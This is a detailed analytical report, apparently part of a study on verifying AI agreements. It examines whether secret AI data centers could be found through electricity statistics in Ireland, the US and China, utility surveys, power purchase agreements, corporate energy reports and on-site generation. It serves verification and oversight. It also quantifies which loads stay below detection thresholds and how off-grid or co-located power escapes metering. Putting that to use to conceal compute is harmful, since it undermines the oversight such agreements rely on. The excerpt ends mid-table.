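### One gigawatt in three countries

A constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year. The next table compares this with electricity use in China, the United States and Ireland. The last row gives the largest constant load that a 1% error in each national total could hide.

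| | China, 2025 | United States, 2024 | Ireland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 10,368 TWh | about 4,090 TWh | 33 TWh |
| Share used by a 1 GW load | 0.08% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Load equal to 1% of use | 11.8 GW | 4.7 GW | 38 MW |

An error of 1% is realistic. Ireland's electricity use in 2022 was first reported as 29,500 GWh, according to Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022*. The figure is now 29,824 GWh. The 324 GWh increase, part of which may be rounding, equals a constant load of 37 MW.

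China's headline figures contain no residual. China Information News (2026), a newspaper run by the national statistics bureau, gives the 2025 totals for agriculture, industry, services and households. These add up exactly to the national total of 10,368.2 TWh.

The US Energy Information Administration combines grid losses and unaccounted-for electricity in one figure, typically around 5% of supply. If a 1 GW load were missing from recorded sales, that figure would rise to about 5.2%. Normal variation in weather, transmission distances and the timing of bills could easily explain such a change.

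The same load in Ireland would be impossible to overlook because it would use more electricity than all the country's known data centers did in 2025.

### Ireland's metered series

Ireland probably has the best public statistics on data center electricity use, because they come from meters. Its Central Statistics Office has published quarterly figures going back to 2015. Data centers used 1,240 GWh that year, or 5% of metered electricity, and 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23%. The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average load of 875 MW.

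The measurements are very stable. The quarterly figures in the CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) add up to 6,969 GWh for 2024. A year later, the office put the 2024 total at 6,973 GWh, a difference equivalent to a continuous load of about half a megawatt.

Identifying data centers' meters is harder because the utility's records do not label them. The CSO searches for the names of known operators, reads industry reports and websites, and checks what business the largest electricity users are in. A secret data center with an unfamiliar name might therefore be counted under "other metered customers", unless the statisticians examined it as a large user and discovered its real business.

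An outsider could still look for an unexpected rise in that category. From 2015 to 2025, the annual change in other customers' electricity use ranged from a fall of 533 GWh to a rise of 688 GWh. The changes typically differed from their average by about 400 GWh (one standard deviation), which is equivalent to a constant load of 46 MW.

| Hidden load, running all year | Energy used | Compared with the standard deviation |
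|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 88 GWh | 0.2 times |
| 60 MW | 526 GWh | 1.3 times |
| 100 MW | 876 GWh | 2.2 times |
| 1 GW | 8,760 GWh | 22 times |

A 60 MW site would therefore be hard to distinguish from a good year for Irish industry, while a 100 MW site might prompt questions. The 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would use only 100 to 140 GWh. If a site opened in July, its first year of electricity use would also be split between two annual figures, making each increase smaller.

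An analyst could reduce the noise by correcting for weather and economic growth, or by using narrower categories. The CSO reports that Ireland's "large energy users", a category that includes the biggest data centers, used 10,812 GWh in 2025. Even if every known data center belonged to this category, 3,149 GWh would remain for other large users. A 60 MW site would account for up to 17% of that remainder, compared with 2% of the electricity used by all customers other than data centers. But a new factory could cause the same increase, so the analyst would still have to identify the customer responsible.

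Few countries offer as much detail. Policies on open electricity data cover only 10% of global electricity use, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that compiles energy statistics.

### Top-down and bottom-up estimates

Where nobody has identified the relevant meters, researchers estimate data center electricity use in one of two ways. A top-down estimate starts with national or utility totals and tries to separate out the data centers. A bottom-up estimate starts with the equipment:

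- electricity use = number of machines × average power per machine × hours in a year × PUE

HEP Journals' *Inconsistent Data Center Energy Estimates Spur New Statistical Governance Framework* (2026) summarizes an article by Yong-Zhen Wang, Te Han and Yi-Ming Wei on the weaknesses of top-down and bottom-up estimates. Top-down estimates miss small data centers inside offices and other mixed-use buildings because official statistics have no separate category for them. Bottom-up estimates rely on laboratory measurements of efficiency and unverified company reports. Published estimates of the world's data center electricity use in 2020 ranged from 196 to 1,200 TWh, a difference equal to a constant load of about 115 GW.

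More recent estimates are closer together. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The estimate is bottom-up and excludes cryptocurrency mining. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that American use will grow by about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies that it was about 185 TWh in 2024. The two figures for 2024 differ by only about 7 TWh, equivalent to an average load of 0.8 GW.

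This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own. If both estimates relied on the same mistaken chip count, both would be wrong. The two forecasts for 2030 are much further apart, at 649 TWh and about 430 TWh.

The count of chips is uncertain even for past years. Berkeley Lab had estimated American use in 2023 at 176 TWh, but Smith and colleagues revised the historical figures slightly downward, mainly because the market research firm that supplies their data had reduced its count of graphics chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. For the specialized AI chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, the firm reports only worldwide shipments. Smith and colleagues assume all of these chips went to the United States, although they know Google runs some elsewhere.

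Assumptions about how servers are used also affect the estimates. In one scenario for 2030, Smith and colleagues keep the equipment the same but assume that servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle. This raises electricity use from 649 to 782 TWh, equivalent to another 15 GW of continuous demand.

Comparing the two methods is useful to a verifier because they can miss different things. An estimate based on chip sales includes chips at a secret site if the owner bought them through normal channels, while an estimate based on customer records omits the site if the owner lied about the business. If chip sales implied far more electricity use than the known data centers could account for, some of the chips might be in hidden data centers.

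The gap would have to be large, though, because a 5% error in the American estimate for 2024 is 9.6 TWh, more than a hidden 1 GW site would use in a year. Chips waiting in warehouses or exported after sale would produce a false gap, and smuggled chips might not appear in a country's sales figures.

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, and use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50%. The 17% growth is about 70 TWh, equal to a constant load of 8 GW, so a hidden site would add little to a total that is already rising quickly.

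### What Europe's reporting rules have captured

The European Union requires data centers of 500 kW or more to report their energy use each year. A 500 kW site could power and cool roughly 250 to 330 H100s. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) analyzes the first reports.

Only about 770 facilities, some 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000, had complied with the reporting requirement, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Because well over a thousand known sites had not reported, a verifier could not treat failure to report as a sign of secret work.

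Even 36% may be too high, because nobody has a complete list of European data centers. The consultants counted sites partly from Data Center Map, a commercial directory whose entries come mainly from operators. A hidden site would be missing from both the reports and the list used to judge how complete they were.

Companies that run data centers for their own use seem especially likely to be missing. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, found that 80 facilities in the Netherlands had reported by September 2024, two months after the deadline. Only three were enterprise data centers, which owners use themselves instead of renting out space or selling computing. A secret AI project would probably also be the only user of its site.

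The European Commission publishes the results only as totals and averages, so an outsider can't look up a particular site. National energy regulators could compare the individual reports with utility records to help find operators that underreported. For new sites, Wang, Han and Wei recommend asking applicants for a grid connection how they will use the building, and linking the answer to its meter data. They expect this to be easier in a country with a centralized grid, such as China.

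### The American count of cryptocurrency mines

The United States has already tried to measure the electricity use of cryptocurrency mining, an industry made up of large, movable computing sites. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) used both kinds of estimate.

For the top-down estimate, the EIA began with the University of Cambridge's estimates of the electricity used by Bitcoin mining worldwide, which ranged from 67 to 240 TWh in 2023. It multiplied these by the American share of mining, about 38%, to get 25 to 91 TWh. The latest available figure for that share was two years old, from January 2022.

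For the bottom-up estimate, the EIA used trade publications, company reports, news articles and mining companies' answers to members of Congress. It identified 137 mines and found the maximum power of 101 of them, a total of 10,275 MW. Assuming that these 101 mines ran at 80% of that on average, it estimated that they used about 70 TWh a year.

The two results are compatible only because the top-down range is so wide. The gap between 25 and 91 TWh is equivalent to a constant load of 7.5 GW. Most of the mines in the count operated openly, and some belonged to companies that published financial reports. The agency said miners were difficult to identify among millions of electricity customers, especially since they often moved in search of cheaper power.

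Estimating AI's electricity use from the top down would be harder than estimating Bitcoin's. Anyone can work out the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin machines, including those in hidden mines, from the public record of transactions. AI training leaves no such record, so an analyst has to start with chip sales.

The EIA had more success with statistics on individual power plants. It linked cryptocurrency mines to five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, whose combined output rose sharply from 2021, when the miners arrived. A growing share of the electricity was used on site. The EIA already knew about these mines from press articles and company reports, but an analyst could search the plant statistics for other little-used plants whose output had suddenly risen.

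To get better data, the EIA decided to survey cryptocurrency miners directly. On January 26, 2024, the White House's budget office gave emergency approval for a mandatory monthly survey, to run from February to July. Two mining companies sued and, according to Reuters reporter Laila Kearney, called the survey rushed and invasive. The EIA withdrew it on March 1. According to *The Federal Government Still Does Not Know How Much Electricity Crypto Mining Uses*, the EIA also agreed in a settlement to destroy the data it had already collected.

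The episode shows that a government can fail to obtain basic electricity figures from companies in its own territory. The miners challenged how the agency imposed the survey, so an AI agreement that relied on similar data would need a firm legal basis for collecting it before inspections began.

### The American data center surveys

The EIA has been more cautious with data centers, starting with the voluntary pilot surveys described earlier. In its letter to Senator Warren, the EIA said it would test a revised questionnaire in at least three more states and finish both rounds by September 30. The questions cover annual electricity use, server equipment, cooling, and on-site power generation, which utility statistics may miss.

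The next step is the annual national survey, which the agency proposed on November 27 as Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News reports that the public can comment until January 26, 2027. The agency expects each response to take nearly nine hours. That should be enough time to describe a site usefully, but the published notice doesn't list the questions.

Utilities may also have to report on computing sites. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to add these sites to Form 861, which utilities use to report their annual sales to homes, businesses and industry. The article also reports that federal regulators have approved a register of customers above 50 MW, including those on the PJM grid in the eastern United States.

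Utility reports have an advantage over a survey of known operators for finding hidden sites, because a utility knows it has a 60 MW customer even if the customer conceals its business. The utility may not know what the customer does, so a register of all large loads would be more useful than one limited to customers it believes are data centers. A register with a 50 MW threshold would probably include the site for the 90-day run, but not a site that spread the same run over a year and so drew less power.

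### What China publishes

China's monthly and annual announcements divide electricity use into four broad categories. In 2025, industry and construction used 6,636.6 TWh, services 1,994.2 TWh, households 1,588.0 TWh and agriculture 149.4 TWh. By Chinese convention, the total includes electricity that factories generate for themselves. Grid losses and power plants' own consumption count as industrial use, which helps explain why the categories leave no residual.

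环球网's *年用电量首超10万亿度 展现中国经济发展活力* (2026) reports that electricity use in China's information transmission, software and IT services rose by 17.0% in 2025. This category should include most commercial data centers, but it also covers telephone networks. An outsider can't convert the increase into megawatts without also knowing the category's consumption in terawatt-hours. A secret government site could also be recorded under industry or another service.

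Growth in the country's electricity use also makes an unexplained load harder to find. Total use rose by 5.0% in 2025, an increase of about 494 TWh, or 56 GW of constant load. The published rate is rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, which represents 9.9 TWh. A new 1 GW data center would use less than that in a year, so it might not change the published rate.

The IEA expects data centers' annual electricity use in China to rise by about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. That is an increase of roughly 170%, which implies that they used about 100 TWh in 2024, or 1% of the country's electricity. These figures come from the IEA's model, and China's public statistics are too broad to confirm them.

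Information about the computers has become scarcer. Chinese institutions were once eager to take part in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, but China no longer submits its most advanced machines. Jack Dongarra, who helped found the ranking, attributes this change to rising political tensions and American export controls.

### Checking Chinese statistics against electricity use

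Economists have long used electricity consumption to check China's gross domestic product (GDP) figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party leader of Liaoning province, told the American ambassador that he followed electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he considered GDP figures unreliable. A leaked diplomatic cable later made the conversation public. The reasoning is that factories need power, so output should not rise quickly for long if electricity use is flat.

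The economist Thomas Rawski made a similar argument in 2001. Official figures showed that China's GDP had grown by about a quarter between 1997 and 2000 while its energy use fell by more than a tenth, and Rawski concluded that the growth figures were exaggerated. But errors in the energy statistics explained part of the discrepancy. China later raised its coal-use figures for those years, after it became clear that many small mines had kept operating without reporting their output.

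Critics also point out that the electricity needed for a given output changes as an economy develops. A bank uses far less than a steel mill that adds the same value to GDP, so a shift toward services can slow electricity growth without any false reporting. In 2013, John Fernald, Israel Malkin and Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared China's GDP figures with electricity use and other indicators, including its trading partners' records of exports to China. They found the official GDP figures broadly consistent with these indicators.

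A verifier would have the opposite concern, that a business was using electricity without producing the expected output. National data are too coarse to show this, because the ratio of electricity use to GDP normally changes by several percent, and 1 GW is less than a thousandth of China's electricity use. Comparing electricity use with output is more promising for an individual factory.

Analysts can also use electricity data to test China's official figure for AI computing power. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported a national total of 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10²¹ operations per second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* contrasts this with the much smaller total for Chinese machines in the Top500. The comparison is misleading because the ministry counts simpler calculations than the Top500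 does. The ministry's total would be about 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard.

That roughly 8- to 16-fold reduction suggests the ministry's figure refers to 16-bit numbers. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the national total is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. The table converts this into power at the meter, using the efficiencies given earlier. For the Huawei chips, it adds 20–40% to the IT power at Horinger for cooling and other overhead. The last row shows how the result would change if the ministry had counted 8-bit operations.

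| Assumption | H100 equivalents | Power at the meter |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, H100s | 1.9 million | 2.9–3.8 GW |
| 16-bit numbers, Huawei chips as at Horinger | 1.9 million | 4.8–5.6 GW |
| 8-bit numbers, H100s | 0.95 million | 1.4–1.9 GW |

With 16-bit numbers and average use of 60–80%, these chips would consume about 15 to 39 TWh a year. That is well within the roughly 100 TWh that the IEA's projection implies for all Chinese data centers in 2024, so the ministry's announcement is not evidence of a large hidden load, but it doesn't rule one out. The low and high estimates differ by 24 TWh, equivalent to a constant 2.7 GW, which is enough for more than 40 sites of 65 MW. The ministry could also have left secret sites out of its total.

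## What do power purchase agreements and company energy reports reveal?

National electricity statistics don't name individual customers. Power purchase agreements and company energy reports identify some of them, because technology companies publicize the clean power they buy and several of the largest publish their yearly electricity use. A verifier can use these documents to account for known loads, but they are much less useful for finding unknown ones because companies choose what to disclose.

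### Contracts that deliver power and contracts that settle a price

A power purchase agreement (PPA) can be physical or financial. Under a physical PPA, the buyer receives the electricity itself, either at a named point on the grid or through a direct line from the plant. Under a financial PPA, also called a virtual PPA, the plant sells its output on its local market and the buyer never receives any of it. The two sides agree on a fixed price and settle the difference:

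- payment from buyer to plant = (fixed price − market price) × plant's output

Suppose the fixed price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the plant generates 1,000 megawatt-hours. If the market price is $40, the buyer pays the plant $10,000. If it is $65, the plant pays the buyer $15,000. The buyer usually also gets a certificate for each megawatt-hour, which it can count toward a climate target. The payments don't depend on how much electricity the buyer uses, so its data centers can be on a different grid from the plant.

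Physical and virtual PPAs make up 90% of the Google clean energy portfolio that S&P Global (2026) tracks. Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture* explains that Google traditionally got its grid connections from utilities and signed separate contracts with clean energy developers to match its consumption. In that arrangement, the utility's records show where the load is, but the clean energy contracts may not.

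Meta's data centers in Louisiana are an example of physical supply, although through a utility rather than a PPA in the strict sense. Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven new gas-fired units there to serve Meta, with a total capacity of more than 5,200 MW. From this, an outsider learns the state, the utility and the rough scale. Allowing for cooling, 5,200 MW could run 2.6 to 3.5 million H100s, but this estimate is probably too high because a utility needs spare capacity for breakdowns. The units' construction schedule would also indicate when Meta expects to need the power.

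Outsiders can learn little about a data center from a purchase that only offsets its consumption on paper, as a financial PPA does. For example, according to Epoch AI, Microsoft plans a 250 MW solar project to match the gas power used by its data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, not to supply the site. A solar farm produces at most about a quarter of its capacity on average, or roughly 60 MW here. Epoch AI has estimated that Fairwater, the complex Microsoft is building in Mount Pleasant, will need 3.3 GW. An analyst who inferred the load from the solar project would underestimate it by a factor of about 50, and could not tell from the solar farm's opening date when the chips start running.

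A contract is easier to interpret when it names a campus whose electricity use is already public. Meta (2025) announced an agreement with XGS Energy for up to 150 MW of geothermal power in New Mexico to support its Los Lunas data center. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) lists the campus's 2024 electricity use as 1,143,067 MWh, an average of 130 MW. A 150 MW geothermal plant running at 90% of capacity would supply 135 MW, close to what the campus already used. But Meta had been matching all its electricity use with clean power since 2020, so the new contract might supply an expansion or replace older purchases.

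Total contracted capacity is even less informative. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft has PPAs for 40 GW of clean power in 26 countries, of which 19 GW is online, while its average load was 4.2 GW in the year to June 2025. But 19 GW of solar farms running at an average of a quarter of their capacity would generate about 42 TWh a year, close to the 37 TWh that Microsoft used, so the difference isn't evidence of secret data centers.

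### Where the contracts become public

The next table lists some large deals and where an outsider could find them. Most are for gas or nuclear power, which can run day and night.

| Supply | Buyer and place | Capacity | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven gas units | Meta, Louisiana | Over 5,200 MW | Entergy's report to securities regulators |
| Gas plant | Meta, Ohio | 200 MW | State regulators' approval |
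| Socrates gas project | Meta, Ohio | 400 MW | Letter on a Senate committee's website |
| El Paso gas project | Meta, Texas | Up to 1,000 MW | The same letter |
| Geothermal | Meta, Los Lunas | Up to 150 MW | Company announcement |
| Nuclear | Amazon, Pennsylvania | Almost 2,000 MW | Buyer's and seller's announcements |

Harder describes the first two projects. In its letter, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) asks Meta's chief executive about pollution from the next two. The two Ohio entries may overlap, so an analyst would have to read both files to avoid counting the same plant twice. Trellis gives the figure for Amazon, which gets its power from Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant. It also reports that Meta has nuclear deals for up to 7.7 GW.

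The seller's filings can be more useful than the buyer's. A data center may be a minor expense for Meta but the main reason a utility builds several power plants, and the utility has to explain those plants to its investors and often to a state regulator. The regulator's case file, or docket, may include a demand forecast and objections from other customers. Much of the contract usually remains secret, though regulators can review the prices. In a reply published by Senator Warren's office, a technology company said the terms of its supply agreements with utilities are mostly confidential apart from what appears in public filings.

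### Electricity use and adjusted emissions

The most useful number in a company's energy report is its total electricity use in megawatt-hours. The emissions from that electricity, which accountants call Scope 2, get more attention but can be misleading. Companies calculate them in two ways:

- location-based emissions = electricity used × average emissions per MWh on the local grid
- market-based emissions = electricity not covered by clean power contracts or certificates × emissions per MWh of the remaining supply

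Location-based emissions roughly follow electricity use, while market-based emissions also depend on the energy contracts and certificates the company bought. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) shows how much the two can differ.

| Microsoft, year to June | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 29.8 TWh | 37.0 TWh | +24% |
| Location-based emissions | 9.96 million tonnes | 12.03 million tonnes | +21% |
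| Market-based emissions | 0.26 million tonnes | 2.71 million tonnes | about 10 times higher |

Microsoft's market-based emissions rose tenfold, mainly because it stopped buying certificates on short-term contracts from existing renewable plants. In North America, these emissions fell from 1,325 to 1,232 tonnes, while electricity use rose by 26%.

Meta's figures for 2024 are more extreme. Its emissions were 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method and 5,967,348 tonnes by the location-based method. Its average load was 2.1 GW, but someone who took the market-based figure as a measure of physical consumption would estimate about half a megawatt.

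Clarity AI's *Data-Center Power Has Quadrupled* (2026) is the original source of the widely repeated figure that data center companies report emissions 76% below what their grid consumption implies. The 76% is the median gap between market-based and location-based emissions in 2024 for a group of software and services companies, up from 41% in 2021. Microsoft's gap, calculated the same way, fell from 97% to 77% in its latest year as its electricity use rose. The gap measures the effect of clean power purchases, not how much electricity companies conceal.

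A claim of 100% renewable electricity can also hide where a company uses electricity. In the Asia-Pacific region, Google's parent company, Alphabet, used 4.49 TWh in 2025 but could allocate only 0.68 TWh of renewable electricity to it, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. Alphabet still reported 100% worldwide because it counts renewable purchases wherever it makes them. Similarly, Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that Microsoft matched all its annual consumption with renewable electricity while developing at least two data centers that will rely on gas.

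These rules may become stricter. Clarity AI reports that the GHG Protocol, which sets the accounting standard, is considering whether to require companies to match clean power to the hour and location of their consumption. If companies had to publish the underlying data, outsiders could see roughly when and where they used electricity, which annual totals don't show.

### Subtracting Microsoft's known sites

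Microsoft used 37,026,353 MWh in the year to June 2025, an average load of 4,227 MW. For the same year, the company published the electricity use of its own data centers in 29 locations, totaling 15,931,489 MWh, or 43% of the company's use. The remainder is 21,094,864 MWh, an average load of 2,408 MW. Microsoft also gives regional totals, so an analyst can see roughly where the remainder was used.

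| Region | Total use | Listed data centers | Remainder | Remainder as average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.9 TWh | 11.7 TWh | 9.2 TWh | 1,052 MW |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 TWh | 3.5 TWh | 6.4 TWh | 734 MW |
| Asia-Pacific | 5.5 TWh | 0.7 TWh | 4.8 TWh | 547 MW |
| Latin America | 0.7 TWh | under 0.01 TWh | 0.7 TWh | 75 MW |

The remaining 2,408 MW has an ordinary explanation, though it could supply around 40 sites big enough for the 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier. The company total includes leased data centers, offices and laboratories, while the list covers only data centers that Microsoft owns. S&P Global notes that leasing is a growing part of the company's strategy. The list also omits electricity used while testing new facilities, and a few small locations that together account for less than 1% of the electricity used by Microsoft's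 own data centers.

The remainder can't show whether Microsoft has a hidden site. If the company left a secret data center out of both the total and the list, the remainder would stay the same. If it included the site only in the total, a load of 50 to 65 MW would increase the remainder by less than 3%. A 1% error in the total would be 42 MW, and Microsoft estimates consumption from a site's capacity where it has no measurements. Its accountants, Deloitte, gave only limited assurance on the company total and did not review the list of sites.

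A verifier with access to Microsoft's leases and meter records could trace all of the remainder to specific sites, but an outsider can do this in only a few places. In Ireland, for example, Microsoft reported 1,309 GWh for its Dublin data centers, and Meta reported 1,077 GWh for its Clonee campus in 2024. Together, these figures equal about a third of the data center electricity that Irish utilities metered in 2024, although Microsoft's reporting year ended six months after the calendar year.

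### Leases, delays and missing totals

Companies report leased space differently, which makes their totals hard to compare. Meta reports leased data centers separately, and they used 3.07 TWh in 2024, or 17% of its electricity. Alphabet's total includes the electricity used by its own computers in leased space, but the company reports the cooling and other overhead there only as emissions, which were 555,000 tonnes in 2025. At Alphabet's average emissions per megawatt-hour, that overhead would be about 1.6 TWh, or an average of 180 MW. The real figure is probably somewhat lower because the emissions include those from producing the fuel.

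A company's reported electricity total may not include the electricity used by computing it rents from a cloud provider. An AI developer can therefore use a great deal of electricity that only its provider reports. Even when the provider lists the site, the listing doesn't identify the user.

The reports also arrive late. Deloitte signed its review of Microsoft's figures on July 9, 2026, more than a year after the period ended. A 90-day training run that began on the first day of that period would have finished 21 months before the signing. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta published its 2025 data on November 19, 2026. Meta's electricity use had risen by 35%, to an implied average load of about 2.8 GW.

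Amazon doesn't publish its total electricity use. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports that the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao ranked Meta first for transparency, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon last. If a company publishes its location-based emissions but no electricity total, an analyst can estimate the total by assuming that its electricity is about as polluting as a competitor's. Applying Alphabet's emissions per megawatt-hour to Microsoft gives 34.6 TWh, which is 6.5% too low. That is a reasonable estimate of Microsoft's overall electricity use, but the error equals a load of 275 MW.

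Water use is a much worse substitute for electricity data. Microsoft publishes both for each location, and its Phoenix data centers withdraw about 75 times as much water per megawatt-hour as those in Dublin. Estimating electricity from water would therefore be unreliable for Alphabet, which publishes water figures for 40 named data center locations but gives electricity only by region.

### Chinese records

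China has its own green electricity certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. Companies can buy them with the electricity or separately. The government has set a target that new data centers in its national computing hubs get most of their electricity from renewable sources. To check this, officials need to know each data center's total consumption as well as its renewable purchases, so they should have useful records on declared sites. A foreign analyst who saw only a certificate purchase would face the same problem as with a financial PPA, because the certificate need not come from a plant near the data center.

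Some large Chinese companies publish energy data. Analysys Mason's *Environmental KPI tracker* (2026) covers Alibaba and Tencent alongside their American competitors. But Clarity AI found that Chinese data center companies don't consistently report both location-based and market-based emissions, which makes it harder to separate changes in electricity use from changes in certificate purchases.

If a listed operator reports its electricity costs in its financial accounts, an analyst can estimate its consumption by dividing those costs by the local price of power. This would give a total for the whole company, so the analyst would need other evidence to estimate each site's share.

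### Companies that have a reason to report

Nearly all these records come from companies that need to satisfy investors, customers or regulators. NRDC's *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails* reports that data center operators signed about half of all corporate clean power contracts in 2025. Investors have asked Meta to explain how its data center expansion fits its climate goals, according to PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Axios notes that no law requires companies to publish many of the environmental figures in their reports, so even a commercial operator could disclose less if this pressure eased.

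A secret state project has no shareholders or climate targets, so it would have no reason to buy renewable energy certificates or publish its electricity use. The absence of these records therefore can't show whether such a project exists.

A hidden data center's power supplier might still have to report to investors. Accounting standards generally require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, though it needn't name the customer. A constant 60 MW load would cost about $32 million a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. That would trigger disclosure only if the supplier's annual revenue were below about $320 million, which rules out most large utilities. A government that owned the power company could also avoid disclosure by not publishing the company's accounts.

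## What traces remain when a data center generates its own power?

An operator with its own power plant may have no electricity supplier whose accounts a verifier could search, and no utility meter that records the site's full load. But a plant that burns fuel needs fuel deliveries and gives off exhaust, noise and heat. A data center that takes 60 MW from the grid releases about 60 MW of heat. If it generates the same power on site with gas turbines that are 35% efficient, it has to burn 171 MW of gas. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat at the site, so the site releases nearly three times as much heat as it would on grid power.

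### Four ways to bypass the meter

The effect on grid records depends on how the plant, the data center and the grid connect to each other.

| Arrangement | Example | What the grid's records lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site plant with a grid connection | OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | The part of the load that the plant supplies | The connection request and purchases from the grid |
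| Fully separate site | Meta's Socrates project in Ohio | The connection request, meter readings and bills | Nothing |
| Dedicated captive plant | SpaceXAI's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies Colossus 2 | The data center's use of the plant's power | The plant's output reports, if it has to file them, and any sales to the grid |
| Data center at an existing power station | Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania | The data center's separate meter reading | The station's connection agreement and its deliveries |

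A utility record that covers only part of a data center's power can mislead a verifier more than no record at all. If a 100 MW data center generates 60 MW itself, the utility's meter shows only the other 40 MW. A verifier relying on that reading would estimate 20,000 to 27,000 H100s instead of 50,000 to 67,000.

Thomas finds in *Bypassing the Grid* that many developers now build generators first and connect to the grid later. Meta's 366 MW gas plant in El Paso, for example, will run entirely off the grid for its first five years. At such a site, the grid connection request, which normally gives early warning, could come years after the chips start running.

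### Where the meter sits at Susquehanna

The Susquehanna nuclear plant has two reactors of 1,260 MW each, according to the American Public Power Association. In 2024 its owner, Talen Energy, announced the sale of a neighboring 960 MW data center campus to Amazon. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* describes a direct connection between the campus and the plant. FERC (2025) calls this co-located load, meaning a customer that connects on the generator's side of the point where the plant joins the grid.

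With both reactors at full power and no data center, 2,520 MW passes through the connection point, ignoring the plant's own use. If the data center takes 300 MW, the grid receives 2,220 MW. A meter at that point records lower output from the plant rather than new demand.

FERC (2024) refused a request from PJM, the grid operator, to raise the co-located load from 300 to 480 MW. The vote was two to one, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2024). The majority held that PJM had not met the "high burden" of justifying its departures from the standard connection agreement. FERC reached the same result on rehearing in April 2025 and lists a challenge to the decision in a federal appeals court.

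The case was about contract terms, not hidden loads. According to the FERC record, Chairman Willie Phillips dissented and would have accepted the agreement while requiring PJM to file regular reports on how it worked in practice. Such reports could give a verifier some of the information that a customer's own meter would have provided.

In June 2025, Talen and Amazon announced a new arrangement in which Susquehanna would send its output to the grid and the local utility would deliver up to 1,920 MW to Amazon's data centers across Pennsylvania. Power Magazine reports that the companies planned to switch during a refueling outage in the spring of 2026. The same computers would then appear in the utility's records as a metered customer.

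FERC has since ordered PJM to reform its rules on co-location. Several parties had argued that co-location falls outside federal authority, but the National Law Review reports that FERC kept control over connecting the generators involved. An American power station that supplies a data center directly should therefore have a federal file, even if the data center has no meter of its own.

### Ordinary companies do this too

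Commercial developers build their own plants mainly because a grid connection can take years. By mid-2026, Thomas, who runs the energy-data firm Cleanview, had identified 59 American data centers planning about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, an earlier edition from the same year, counted 46 sites and 56 GW.

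Little of this capacity exists yet.

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. The range is wide because many projects lack a tenant, a permit or a fuel supply. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives the example of Fermi America, which describes its huge Texas project as under construction. Satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months, because the company had not signed a tenant and could not raise the money.

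A second forecast, from the analytics firm Enverus, is also well below the developers' plans. Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the capacity added in the United States (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

If anything like that happens, a private power plant will be weak evidence that a data center is hidden. Even if every hidden data center had its own plant, and 36% of legitimate new ones did too, finding a plant would multiply the odds that a site was hidden by only about 2.8. A suspicion of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 360. This calculation is rough because the Enverus figure is a share of capacity, not of sites. Factories with their own plants would weaken the evidence further. An undeclared plant, or one much too large for the business beside it, would be a better reason to inspect.

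### Fuel deliveries, equipment and permits

A plant's fuel use follows from its output:

- fuel energy = electricity generated ÷ efficiency

The table shows how much fuel a 60 MW plant uses when running day and night. That is about enough power for the 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier. It assumes an efficiency of 35% for gas turbines and coal plants, and 40% for diesel engines.

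| Fuel | Amount each day | Usual delivery |
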